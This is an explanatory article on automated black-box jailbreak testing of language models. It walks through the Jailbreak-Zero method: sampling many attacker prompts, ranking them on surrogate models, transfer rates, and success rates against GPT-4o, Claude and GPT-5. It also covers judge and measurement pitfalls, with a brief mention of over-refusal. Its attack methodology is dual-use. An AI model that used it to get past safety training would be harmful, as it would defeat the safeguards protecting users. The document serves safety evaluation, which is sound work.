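# Zero-shot and fine-tuned black-box jailbreak attackers, and whether their attacks survive safety training

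## What a black-box jailbreak test is and who takes part

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. A jailbreak test measures how often such prompts succeed. In an automated test, a second language model writes the prompts, and in the black-box version, that second model has access only to the first model's replies.

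Asking a model plainly for something harmful is a different test, and usually an easier one to pass. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, ran both kinds of test for the industry consortium MLCommons. They sent 264 harmful requests to eight openly available models, first plainly and then disguised with known jailbreak techniques. On average, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. It rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smallest models, but fell for three of the larger ones. Those three may be robust to the jailbreaks, but Maple and colleagues say they may also have failed to understand the disguised text, or refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, regardless of what it asked for.

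Their attacks came from a fixed, curated set, whereas an attacker model writes new prompts for whatever harm the tester describes. The tester can also train the attacker further against a particular target model.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" interchangeably, and research papers sometimes do too. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines prompt injection as an attack that exploits the way an application combines untrusted text with instructions from a more trusted party, such as the company that built the application. The attack works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model processes while working for someone else.

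*SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, since the attacker wants content that the model's own safety training forbids. It defines an injection by its mechanism, whatever the attacker wants. A planted sentence that makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor is therefore an injection but not a jailbreak, because it breaks only the shop's rules. Talking a chatbot that has no application instructions into producing forbidden content is a jailbreak but not an injection, because there are no such instructions to override.

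Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections also usually involve different people. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the jailbreaker is typically the user, who controls the model's input directly. Whoever writes an indirect injection is a third party, and NIST points out that the user is often the one harmed.

An attack can be both a jailbreak and a prompt injection, since injected text may contain a jailbreak. But a good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on the other. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) points out that a system that withstands every jailbreak may still be vulnerable to direct injection, in which a user gets the model to do something harmless but contrary to the operator's instructions. A jailbreak test would miss this weakness because it measures only refusals of harmful requests.

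### Four roles and one attempt

The *victim model* is the model whose safety training is being tested. The *attacker model* is the language model that writes prompts to send to it. The *judge*, which can be a person or another model, decides whether a reply is harmful. NIST describes automated red teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) with only these three. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) often adds a fourth, the *surrogate model*, which is openly available. The tester tries out prompts on the surrogate, then sends the best ones to the victim.

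An attempt begins with a description of a harm, either one sentence about a specific behaviour or a policy that defines a whole class of forbidden content. Hu and colleagues, at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, took their policies from Llama Guard, a Meta safety classifier with 14 categories, including violent crimes, defamation and privacy.

The attacker receives the description of the harm and an instruction to write a prompt that would make another model produce such content. In practice the tester asks for a thousand or more prompts, and each is tested the same way. The surrogate, which runs on the tester's own machines, answers the prompt several times, because it can refuse once and comply the next time. The judge marks each answer as safe or unsafe. If the prompt scores well enough, the tester sends it to the victim. The judge then compares the victim's reply with the original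 description to decide whether the attempt succeeded.

A surrogate saves the attacker from sending the victim thousands of prompts that mostly fail. Commercial services limit how many requests a customer may send, and large models are costly to run. Using a surrogate relies on *transfer*, the tendency of a prompt that works on one model to work on another. Hu and colleagues found that prompts transferred in most of their cases. A developer who can query the victim freely can skip the surrogate and score proposals on the victim itself, so the result doesn't depend on transfer.

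The attacker in this walk-through did not need to see any of the victim's replies. An off-the-shelf attacker that works only from the harm description is called a *zero-shot attacker*. Some methods use iterative refinement, repeatedly giving the attacker the victim's reply and asking for a better prompt. A *fine-tuned attacker* is one whose weights the tester has changed using the record of which prompts worked on a particular victim.

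### What a black-box attacker lacks

NIST classifies attackers by what they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker may be able to send queries but knows little or nothing else, and gray-box attackers fall somewhere in between. Query access also varies, since some services let users adjust how random the output is, or return each word's probability along with the text. In the strict sense, *black-box access* means that the attacker can only send prompts and read replies, and can't see weights, gradients or internal states.

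Gradients are the most useful thing a black-box attacker lacks. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set by training and determine how the model responds to any text. Someone who has the weights can calculate how a small change in the input would alter the probability of a given output. The result is a gradient, which an attacker can use to estimate which token (a word or a piece of one) to swap to make a compliant answer more likely. The best-known method of this kind is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes GCG as repeatedly editing a string at the end of the request, choosing each substitution from a shortlist of promising tokens.

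A black-box attacker doesn't have this slope, so it must send each new prompt and read the response to find out whether the change helped.

Working without gradients is in one sense a severe handicap, but gradient methods have problems too. Wu and colleagues note that the repeated optimisation can take a lot of computation and that the access it needs is unrealistic in many settings. The resulting strings are often gibberish, so they are a poor guide to what users might type. An attacker can still use gradient methods against a closed model by working out a string on an open model and hoping that it transfers.

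Developers hold the model's weights but may choose to test without them because most outsiders won't have them. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, as they use the interfaces that everyone uses, and recommends white-box analysis for testing a system against worst-case adversaries. A low success rate in a black-box test is therefore evidence about attackers who use those interfaces. It is weak evidence that a model with public weights would resist attack, because anyone can compute gradients on such a model or train the refusals away.

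### Sampling, fine-tuning and safety fine-tuning

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and *sampling* means drawing one at random according to those probabilities. An attacker given the same instruction a thousand times will therefore write many different prompts, though some will be near copies of each other. The victim usually samples too, so a single refusal or harmful reply doesn't show how often it would refuse the same prompt.

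Training sets a model's weights. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Unlike prompting, it changes the weights, so the effect persists without instructions in the prompt.

*Safety fine-tuning* applies this to refusals. Developers may show the model harmful requests paired with the answers they want, or they may have people compare replies and then reward the model for the kind people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). This training can also make the model refuse harmless questions that contain dangerous-sounding words. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) calls this "overkill", though the more common name is *over-refusal*. A model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of zero, so a falling rate means little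 until someone has also checked how the model handles harmless requests.

The test uses fine-tuning on both sides. The tester trains the attacker towards prompts that worked, and trains the victim to refuse them.

### Why do without hand-written strategies?

Hu and colleagues note that experienced people are good at breaking models. Many automated attackers rely on that experience. Their designers give them *hand-written strategies*, such as role-play scenarios or, in one well-known method, a catalogue of 40 persuasion techniques. The attacker then applies these strategies to a given request.

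Inventing attack strategies by hand takes skilled testers' time, which is scarce, and the strategies become outdated. A developer may revise its policy on what counts as harmful, so that old strategies target the wrong things, and vendors keep changing the models. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) observes that any particular jailbreak becomes less effective as vendors update their models and filters, while the underlying weakness persists. A test that relies on old strategies can therefore show an improvement that would not appear under a new attack.

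For someone responsible for a model, the worst problem is probably poor coverage. An attacker given a list of strategies tries those strategies and similar ones, so it misses failures that no expert thought of. There may be many such failures, each one rare. An attacker given only a description of the harm could find them, but testers need to measure whether it does, because a model without guidance can be quite repetitive.

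Even in a test without strategies, people write the description of the harm, word the attacker's instruction and choose the judge. A mistake in any of these will affect the whole test.

### Where the method came from

The idea of using one language model to test another goes back at least to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, by Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind (2022). They objected that paid human testers were effective but expensive, which limited the number and variety of failures found.

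"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" tested a chatbot made from Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also served as the attacker, and a much smaller version of it, fine-tuned to recognise offensive language, was the judge. Given a one-line instruction and no hand-written questions, the attacker wrote half a million questions that could open a conversation. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of them, or 18,444 in total.

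Perez and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had worked, and used reinforcement learning to reward it when the victim's reply was offensive. The most aggressive version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. Repeating one successful approach in this way is now known as *mode collapse*. An attacker trained with a stronger penalty for straying from its starting point wrote questions that were about as difficult and varied as those of paid human adversaries.

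These figures do not carry over to present-day jailbreak tests, because a written prompt told the chatbot how to behave, and the test measured whether it would say something offensive, not whether it would keep refusing. According to the paper, if no question draws a harmful reply, the tester has evidence of low risk only on questions like the ones tried. But the test already had a separate attacker, victim and judge, and it compared an attacker that has only a prompt with one that has trained on the victim's replies.

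Among the possible repairs, Perez and colleagues listed further training of the victim on the failures found. Hu and colleagues built this into the test, running several rounds in which they hardened the victim against successful prompts and trained the attacker again on the hardened model. Laid out in order, a test of this kind has five steps:

1. Define success: which harms count, who judges the replies, and how many tries the attacker gets.
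2. Attack the victim with a zero-shot attacker.
3. Fine-tune the attacker on the victim's replies and attack again.
4. Retrain the victim on the prompts that succeeded.
5. Attack the retrained victim.

The test measures how much an attacker gains by adapting to one victim, which is the difference between the results of steps 2 and 3, provided that both attackers had the same number of tries. It also measures how much of the attackers' success remains after safety training. Step 5 needs new prompts for this, because a victim may have learned to refuse little beyond the old ones. Some of the new prompts must come from an attacker that has trained on the retrained victim.

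## Defining success through targets, judges and budgets

Hu and colleagues report that the same untrained attacker had a success rate of 99.5% against OpenAI's GPT-4o and 21.1% against Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller open model from Meta. The two rates count different things and come from tests with different targets, judges and numbers of tries, so they don't show that the smaller model is five times safer. A tester has to decide what to count and choose the target, judge and number of tries before the first attack.

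### Fixed lists of behaviours

The 99.5% comes from a fixed list of targets. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) published 510 descriptions of harmful behaviour in *HarmBench* for comparing attacks and defences. They used GPT-4 to summarise the acceptable-use policies of four AI companies, then described behaviours that most reasonable people would not want a public model to carry out.

Of the 510 behaviours, 200 are "standard", each a self-contained sentence. The others ask for copyrighted text or come with a supporting document or image. Hu and colleagues attack 200 behaviours, presumably the standard ones. If so, their test leaves out the behaviours that refer to a specific document or image. Mazeika and colleagues added those to capture harm beyond what a search engine makes possible, since a search is of little use for such specific requests.

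With a list of behaviours, everyone attacks the same targets, and a developer can see whether a behaviour that failed last month still fails. But like a list of attack strategies, it covers only what its authors thought of, and it goes out of date.

Some entries on such lists are also harmless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier jailbreak study, which had reported baseline success rates of 31% to 52%, depending on the model, with no attack. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they found only one where compliance would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. Many of the prompts asked only whether the model could do something. The earlier study had named political activities as the category with the highest success rate on two OpenAI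 models.

For a test that includes safety training, the biggest problem with a list of behaviours is memorisation. The HarmBench behaviours are public. A victim fine-tuned to refuse them may learn to refuse those specific behaviours, which would raise its score even if it is no safer against similar requests. Mazeika and colleagues tried to limit this by setting aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for testing, and by forbidding anyone to tune an attack or a defence on the test set or on close paraphrases of it. But outsiders usually can't check what a company trained on, so they can't tell whether it followed the rule. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point about benchmarks in general. If developers trained the newer version of a system on the benchmark, even without telling the testers, its score can't be used to compare the two versions.

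### Written policies

Hu and colleagues prefer policies, which leave the attacker to find its own examples. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a classifier that reads a written policy together with a conversation, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories violated. During training, Inan and colleagues removed categories from some of the policies and changed the labels to match, so that the classifier would apply only the categories it was given. A developer can therefore rewrite the policy without retraining the classifier, but should check that it still judges well.

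The original Llama Guard policy had six categories, and Inan and colleagues called it a sample, not meant to be comprehensive. The version in Hu and colleagues' study has 14: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, and code interpreter abuse.

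When a written policy defines success, the attacker writes new prompts for every test, so the victim model can't memorise a fixed list. If the rules change, the tester only has to edit a paragraph of the policy.

Defining targets by policy also leaves gaps. "Non-violent crimes" covers everything from vandalism to money laundering and hacking, and an attacker told to elicit anything in that category will do best by finding whatever is easiest. A high success rate shows that the victim fails somewhere in the category, but the developer may learn nothing about the request it worries about most, which a list would test every time.

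The categories are also uneven. "Specialised advice" covers any reply that contains specialised financial, medical or legal advice, including many harmless replies. "Defamation" and "elections" cover only false statements, but a classifier that reads only the conversation cannot reliably check facts. Chouldechova and colleagues also warn against ranking a model's weaknesses by category, because nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts and those in one category may be much harder than those in another.

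Policies are probably the better main target for a test that later retrains the victim, because memorisation would undermine the central measurement. A short, private list of the worst behaviours can ensure that those are tested too.

### Coverage, diversity and fidelity

With an open-ended target, an attacker could score well by finding one good prompt and varying it slightly. Hu and colleagues therefore use three measures in addition to the success rate.

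*Coverage* is the share of policies on which the attacker finds enough different successful prompts. Let P be the number of policies, L the number of languages, and x(p,l) the number of unique successful prompts found for policy p in language l within a fixed budget. Then

Coverage = (1/PL) · Σₚ Σₗ 1[x(p,l) > N]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Hu and colleagues set N at 1,000 for a budget of 10,000 prompts, so a policy counts as covered when more than 10% of the prompts succeed. In their experiments they generate 20,000 prompts per policy and keep the 10% rule, which raises the bar to 2,000 successes.

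They count a successful prompt as unique only if its overlap with every earlier success is below 1/3. The overlap between two prompts is the number of adjacent token pairs found in both, divided by the number found in either. They chose the cutoff by looking at examples.

The policy experiments use only English, so L is 1 and coverage must be a multiple of 1/14. The paper reports 85.9% for several fine-tuned attackers, which looks like an error for 85.7% (12 of 14), since all its other coverage figures are multiples of 1/14. The coarseness of the measure matters more, because coverage rises by about seven percentage points if the success rate on a single policy moves from 9.9% to 10.1%.

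*Diversity* is the average number of topics, n(p,l), among up to 1,000 successful prompts for each policy and language:

Diversity = (1/PL) · Σₚ Σₗ n(p,l)

To count topics, Hu and colleagues use an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers so that prompts with similar meanings lie close together. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN then groups neighbouring prompts. Each group counts as one topic, and so does each prompt that belongs to no group. The total depends on the maximum distance allowed between neighbours, which they set at 0.3 for their main results. The counts changed at other settings, but an attacker trained for diversity always covered more topics than one that wasn't.

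A policy with fewer than 1,000 successes contributes all of them. One with 50 successes can cover at most 50 topics, so an attacker that succeeds more often also has an advantage on diversity.

*Fidelity* measures how closely the prompts resemble what real users type. It relies on perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts a text well. For a text with K predicted tokens and a model that gives each token a probability based on the ones before it,

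PPL = exp(−(1/K) · Σ log probability of each token)

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, on real user prompts from a dataset called ShareGPT. With that model they computed the perplexity of the real prompts, PPL(real), and of the generated prompts for each policy, PPL(p). Then

Fidelity = (1/P) · Σₚ PPL(real) / PPL(p)

If real prompts had a perplexity of 30 and generated ones 60, fidelity would be 0.5. Neither fidelity nor diversity has a pass mark. The name "fidelity" overstates what the score measures, since very formulaic prompts are easy to predict and could in principle score above 1.

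Improving one measure often worsens another. Hu and colleagues suggest prioritizing coverage when looking for risks, diversity when collecting data for safety training, and fidelity when estimating how often real users would get a harmful reply.

### Any of 30, or all of five

The 99.5% success rate means that the attacker broke 199 of the 200 behaviours. It had 30 prompts for each behaviour, preselected from a larger pool by testing them on surrogate models, and sent each prompt to GPT-4o once. A behaviour counted as broken if any of the 30 replies was harmful.

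The 21.1% is the share of prompts that succeeded, averaged over the 14 policies. Llama 3.1 8B answered each prompt five times, with no preselection, and a prompt counted as a success only if the judge marked all five replies harmful.

These rules can give very different success rates. Suppose each reply has the same chance of being harmful, independently of the others. If that chance is p, at least one of 30 replies is harmful with probability 1 − (1 − p)^30. If the chance for each reply to a given prompt is q, all five replies are harmful with probability q^5.

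| Chance that one reply is harmful | At least one of 30 | All five of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26.0% | below 0.0001% |
| 5% | 78.5% | below 0.0001% |
| 16.2% | 99.5% | 0.01% |
| 50% | above 99.9% | 3.1% |
| 75% | above 99.9% | 23.7% |
| 90% | above 99.9% | 59.0% |

If each of a victim's replies had a 16.2% chance of being harmful, the victim would score 99.5% under the first rule and 0.01% under the second. Each reply would need about a 73% chance of being harmful for the victim to score 21.1% under the second rule.

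The choice of target model probably explains little of the gap. The same attacker succeeded on every behaviour in the HarmBench list against Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model used for the 21.1% result.

Mazeika and colleagues instead define the attack success rate as the percentage of individual test prompts that produce the behaviour, so a "HarmBench success rate" can mean a share of prompts in one paper and a share of behaviours in another. They also have the victim always pick its most probable next token, which removes random variation between samples. They fixed the number of tokens the victim generates at 512 because they found that changing it could shift the success rate by up to 30% under older scoring methods.

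### Where the independence assumption fails

Five replies to the same prompt are independent draws, as long as the victim's settings stay the same. But some prompts may work more often than others, so the all-five success rate doesn't determine the share of all replies that are harmful. If 21.1% of prompts always work and the rest never do, both figures are 21.1%. If every prompt is equally likely to work, an all-five rate of 21.1% means that about 73% of replies are harmful. Without more detail, the published 21.1% is compatible with any share between the two.

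The assumption is weaker still for the 30 prompts. One attacker wrote them all for the same behaviour, and the same surrogates selected them, so a victim that refuses one will probably refuse others like it. Behaviours also differ in difficulty. If half of them have a 10% chance per try and the other half are unbreakable, the average chance is 5%. The table gives 78.5% for that average, but the true any-of-30 rate would be 48%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) adds that the formula need not hold for adaptive attacks, because an attacker that learns from each refusal changes its chances of success.

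This unevenness shows up in real data. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful requests to Llama 2 chat models under 49 settings of output randomness, and sampled 49 answers per request under each setting. The success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the output became more random. The extra randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which was often enough to produce a success within 49 tries.

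Many tries can make up for having no jailbreak method. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one try each, none succeeded by their strictest judge. With 100 tries each, half succeeded at least once by the same judge, or about 42% by an informal check by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% on a different set of requests with 50 tries and very random output. In the earlier study, which used a somewhat different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on the same model, and most scored below 60%.

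If an attack gets 30 tries, the tester should therefore also send the plain request 30 times with the same settings, rather than once, and credit the attacker only with its improvement over that baseline.

### How far to trust the judge

For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, Hu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and then had people check its positive verdicts. Two reviewers read each reply, and a reply counted as harmful only if both agreed. The reviewers confirmed 389 of 475 replies (81.9%) and all 199 behaviours.

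Agreement was higher for behaviours than for replies because a behaviour needs only one confirmed reply, not because the judge was better at recognising harmful behaviours. If each positive verdict has an 18% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, a behaviour with one positive verdict has an 82% chance of confirmation. With two the chance is 97%, and with three it is over 99%, so the wrong verdicts that remain no longer affect the total.

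This works only when the victim produces harmful replies. Against a robust victim, taking the best of many tries makes false positives worse. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. Even if no behaviours were broken, it would report 39.5% of them as broken over 50 independent tries per behaviour, and 26% over 30 tries. So the perfect agreement on 199 behaviours is good evidence about GPT-4o under that attack, but much weaker evidence that the same judge would be reliable after safety training, when most replies are harmless.

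The all-five rule should protect against random errors by the judge, which are unlikely to occur five times in a row. Hu and colleagues adopted it for the policy tests because their judge there, Llama Guard 3, is cheaper and less capable. Reviewers checked 140 prompts that had passed the rule and confirmed 118, or 84.3%. For each of the other 22, the judge had marked all five replies harmful, but the reviewers found that none were. Random mistakes can't plausibly explain these 22 prompts, because a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in five at random would flag five in a row only about three times in 10,000. More likely, Llama Guard 3 consistently mislabels certain kinds of reply, an error the all-five rule doesn't correct.

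The 84.3% also reflects a lenient standard. A prompt passed the test only if the judge found five harmful replies, but the reviewers confirmed it if they found just one. All of these checks started from replies that the judge had already called harmful, so they can't show how many harmful replies it missed.

### What judge errors do to a comparison

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of both kinds of error on a one-try success rate. Let α be the true rate, TPR the share of harmful replies that the judge correctly flags, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. On average,

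reported rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In their example, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. It reports 46% for one and 60% for the other because its mix of errors differs between them. The figures fit a judge that catches 76% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of harmless ones on the first model, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second.

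The same formula applies to one model before and after safety training. Suppose the true rate falls from 50% to 5%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones both before and after. The measured rate then falls from 50% to 14%, so a tenfold improvement appears to be less than fourfold. A victim that never gave a harmful reply would still score 10%.

The judge's error rates may also change, since retraining changes how the victim writes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two different judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe replies for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. A victim trained to give safe answers in a new style could likewise look less safe than it is.

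Changing the judge can move an attack from first place to last. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks on three small open models with three judges. The first judge counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the second was a fine-tuned classifier, and the third was a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, told to rate how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack that translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic came first under the phrase check, at 96.0%, and last under Qwen3, at 2.7%. The researchers read the 50 final replies from one victim model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. No judge was consistently the strictest, since the classifier gave zero to a fictional-scenario attack that Qwen3 scored at 37.3%. The experiment doesn't settle which judge is best, because Nguyen and colleagues had not validated the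 Qwen3 judge against human labels.

Mazeika and colleagues suggest quick checks to run before trusting a judge. The judge should flag a reply that opens with a refusal and then complies. It should not flag random harmless paragraphs, or harmful text about something other than the behaviour being tested. Many previously used classifiers did badly on these checks.

They also advise against scoring an attack with the same judge that guided it. This matters most for a fine-tuned attacker. In the policy tests, Hu and colleagues use Llama Guard 3 both to select the successful prompts they train their attacker on and to score the trained attacker. If Llama Guard 3 consistently labels some kinds of harmless reply as harmful, the attacker can learn to write prompts that elicit those replies, and its measured success rate will rise without any more harm. A second judge not used in training, or a separate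 human check on each attacker, would show how much of a gain is real.

### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. Published comparisons often fail the first condition. In one they examine, a method that varied the victim's output settings scored 89% with 392 tries per request, while the gradient attack GCG scored 31% with one. With 392 independent tries, even a 1% chance per try produces at least one success 98% of the time.

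Nguyen and colleagues varied the number of replies from the victim that each attack could use. An attack that rewrites prompts beat a fictional-scenario attack by 64% to 32% when it could use up to 25 replies and the other could use one. When both could use up to five, the rewriting attack lost by 16% to 66%. The change also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not account for the whole reversal. Still, a paper that reported only the first result would have misled readers with a small budget about which attack works better for them.

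A developer testing one model controls every step, which someone comparing papers cannot do. The developer can give the zero-shot and fine-tuned attackers the same number of tries and keep the victim's output settings fixed. People can also check a sample of verdicts for each attacker and each version of the victim, including replies the judge called safe. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of tries, since the attack with the higher success rate after one try may have the lower rate after 30. All of this requires a record of every prompt, reply and verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues found that existing logs often lacked the detail needed to recompute a success rate under a different definition, so they had to run their own experiments.

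## Zero-shot generation by sampling many prompts and keeping the best

An attacker that has not been trained against the victim or given a list of strategies writes many prompts that fail. Jailbreak-Zero (Hu et al.) therefore has the attacker write 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour, tests them all on two small open models, and sends only the best 30 to the victim.

### From 1,000 candidates to 30

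Hu and colleagues use Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, as the attacker. They describe one harmful behaviour to it and ask for a prompt that would get a safety-trained model to carry it out. They tell the attacker to think of an approach first, but don't suggest any. They run the same instructions 1,000 times per behaviour.

Two surrogates, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3 RR 8B, then each answer every prompt five times. Llama 3 RR 8B is a version of Llama 3 that researchers had hardened against jailbreaks. A classifier from HarmBench judges the ten replies to each prompt, and the number it marks harmful is the prompt's score. The 30 highest-scoring prompts go to the victim, which answers each once.

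For the 200 HarmBench behaviours, this comes to 200,000 prompts, two million surrogate replies and as many verdicts, but only 6,000 queries to the victim. The ranking doesn't depend on the victim, so a tester can reuse the same 6,000 prompts on the next model with little extra computation, but the prompts aren't adapted to any victim's weaknesses.

### Why many weak attempts can beat one polished attempt

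Since one working prompt is enough, only the best few of the 1,000 matter. Suppose 20 of them get a harmful reply nine times in ten and the other 980 never do. A tester who sent the victim 30 prompts at random would get at least one harmful reply about 42% of the time. Ten replies per prompt are enough to tell the two kinds apart, so if the tester can score the prompts on the victim itself, all 20 good ones will be in the top 30, and sending those 30 will almost always succeed.

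With a surrogate, some of the 20 prompts will fail on the victim. Even if each had only a 10% chance of working there, independent of the others, at least one would work 88% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because near-copies tend to fail together and Hu and colleagues describe no step that removes them from the 30.

Step-by-step refinement instead improves a single prompt repeatedly, so a poor initial idea can waste many steps. Independent samples avoid this problem and are likely to cover more topics, which helps if the developer wants to train the victim on them later. However, when sampling independently, the attacker doesn't use feedback from failed prompts, so later prompts are no better on average than earlier ones.

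An earlier attack, Best-of-N jailbreaking, introduced by Hughes and colleagues in 2024, relies even more on repetition. It repeatedly makes random changes to a prompt and sends the altered versions to the victim. Hu and colleagues list its success rate as 88.7% on GPT-4o and 78.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they note that its prompts contain gibberish.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) reports that the success rate of Best-of-N follows a power law in the number of attempts. More attempts keep helping, but each further gain takes more attempts than the last, because some behaviours are much harder to elicit than others. Suppose a third of behaviours have a 10% chance of success per try, a third 1%, and a third 0.1%. Three tries per behaviour would succeed on about 10% of the behaviours, 30 tries on 42%, 300 on 74%, and 3,000 on 98%.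 Jailbreak-Zero makes most of its tries on the surrogates, where they are cheap.

The judge that ranks the prompts therefore matters. Panfilov and colleagues ran one attack with different judges giving feedback, while a separate, fixed judge scored the results. The choice of feedback judge made almost no difference when all 25 prompts for a behaviour counted, but success rose with the feedback judge's capability when only the top-ranked prompt counted. Jailbreak-Zero discards 97% of its prompts before sending any to the victim, so a poor ranking could make it discard many that would have succeeded.

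### How well prompts transfer

Hu and colleagues measured transfer between five open models in their policy-based test. They took every prompt that had succeeded on one model and sent it to the others. The table gives the percentage that succeeded again.

| Found on | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 24B | Mistral 8B | Qwen 2.5 8B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | – | 86.4 | 84.1 | 87.3 | 81.3 |
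| Mistral 24B | 62.5 | – | 86.1 | 89.0 | 84.6 |
| Mistral 8B | 61.8 | 87.5 | – | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 8B | 61.0 | 85.9 | 84.3 | – | 87.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 89.4 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 88.6 | – |

Prompts found on Llama, the hardest of these models to break, worked on the others 81% to 87% of the time. Prompts found on the Mistral models or Qwen 2.5 worked on Llama only 61% to 63% of the time. A tester should therefore choose a surrogate that is at least as hard to break as the victim, even though fewer prompts will work on it. The hardened Llama 3 RR is thus a sensible choice.

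The 89.4% transfer rate from Qwen 3 32B to Llama is probably an error. If all the models received the same prompts, the number of prompts that break both models in a pair must be the same in both directions. The other entries for Qwen 3 32B then imply that about 29% of all prompts succeed on it. If 89.4% of those also worked on Llama, they would make up 26% of all prompts, but only 21.1% of all prompts work on Llama. A figure near 59% would fit the rest of the table.

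Some of the transfer may also come from the judge's errors. Llama Guard 3 scored this test, and it probably mislabels certain harmless replies consistently. A prompt that elicits such replies could be counted as a successful attack on every model even if none of the replies were harmful.

These are all open models of moderate size. Hu and colleagues don't report what share of the 30 prompts per behaviour worked on GPT-4o. If the 475 replies that reviewers checked were all the replies the judge marked as successful, fewer than 8% of the 6,000 prompts worked, even though at least one prompt worked for 199 of the 200 behaviours. Success on nearly every behaviour therefore doesn't show that individual prompts transfer well.

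### Results on HarmBench

Among open models, Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 78% of behaviours against Llama 2 7B, while the best rival attack in the comparison succeeded on 60%. Against Llama 3 8B, Jailbreak-Zero and one rival both succeeded on all of them. Against Llama 3 RR, Jailbreak-Zero succeeded on 83% and the next best attack on 44%.

The last of these figures isn't evidence of transfer, because Llama 3 RR was one of the two surrogates, and the attack had already scored every candidate prompt on five of that model's replies. Llama 3 8B is closely related to the other surrogate. The attack had its lowest success rate on Llama 2 7B, the most distant relative of the surrogates among the three models. For these open models, the same HarmBench classifier ranked the prompts and scored the final replies, which Mazeika and colleagues advise against.

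The success rates were 99.5% on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both closed models from 2024. Hu and colleagues later tested several newer models, most of which were harder to break.

| Victim | Behaviours broken |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 95.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 87.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 64.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.5% |
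| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 23.0% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 14.0% |

Even the newer models are from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. The two gpt-oss models are open models from OpenAI. "Reasoning" is text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers, and users can set how much of it GPT-5 produces. Hu and colleagues say they didn't test the "thinking mode" of Claude 4.5, so the model presumably answered without extended reasoning in the tests that gave the 70.5% figure.

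The results for GPT-5 are too uncertain to show whether reasoning helps the model refuse. In the later version of the paper by Hu and colleagues, the attack success rate falls from 23.0% to 14.0% as reasoning increases from minimal to low, but an earlier preprint gave the two figures the other way round. The later version is probably the corrected one.

Hu and colleagues could not properly test GPT-5 at medium reasoning because the service rejected most of their prompts with an error message and returned no reply from the model. They suspect a defence outside the model, such as a filter on incoming prompts. The preprint reports this as a success rate of 0%, which describes the whole service and is not evidence about the model's own safety training. A developer testing the model itself should switch such filters off, or at least count blocked prompts separately from refusals.

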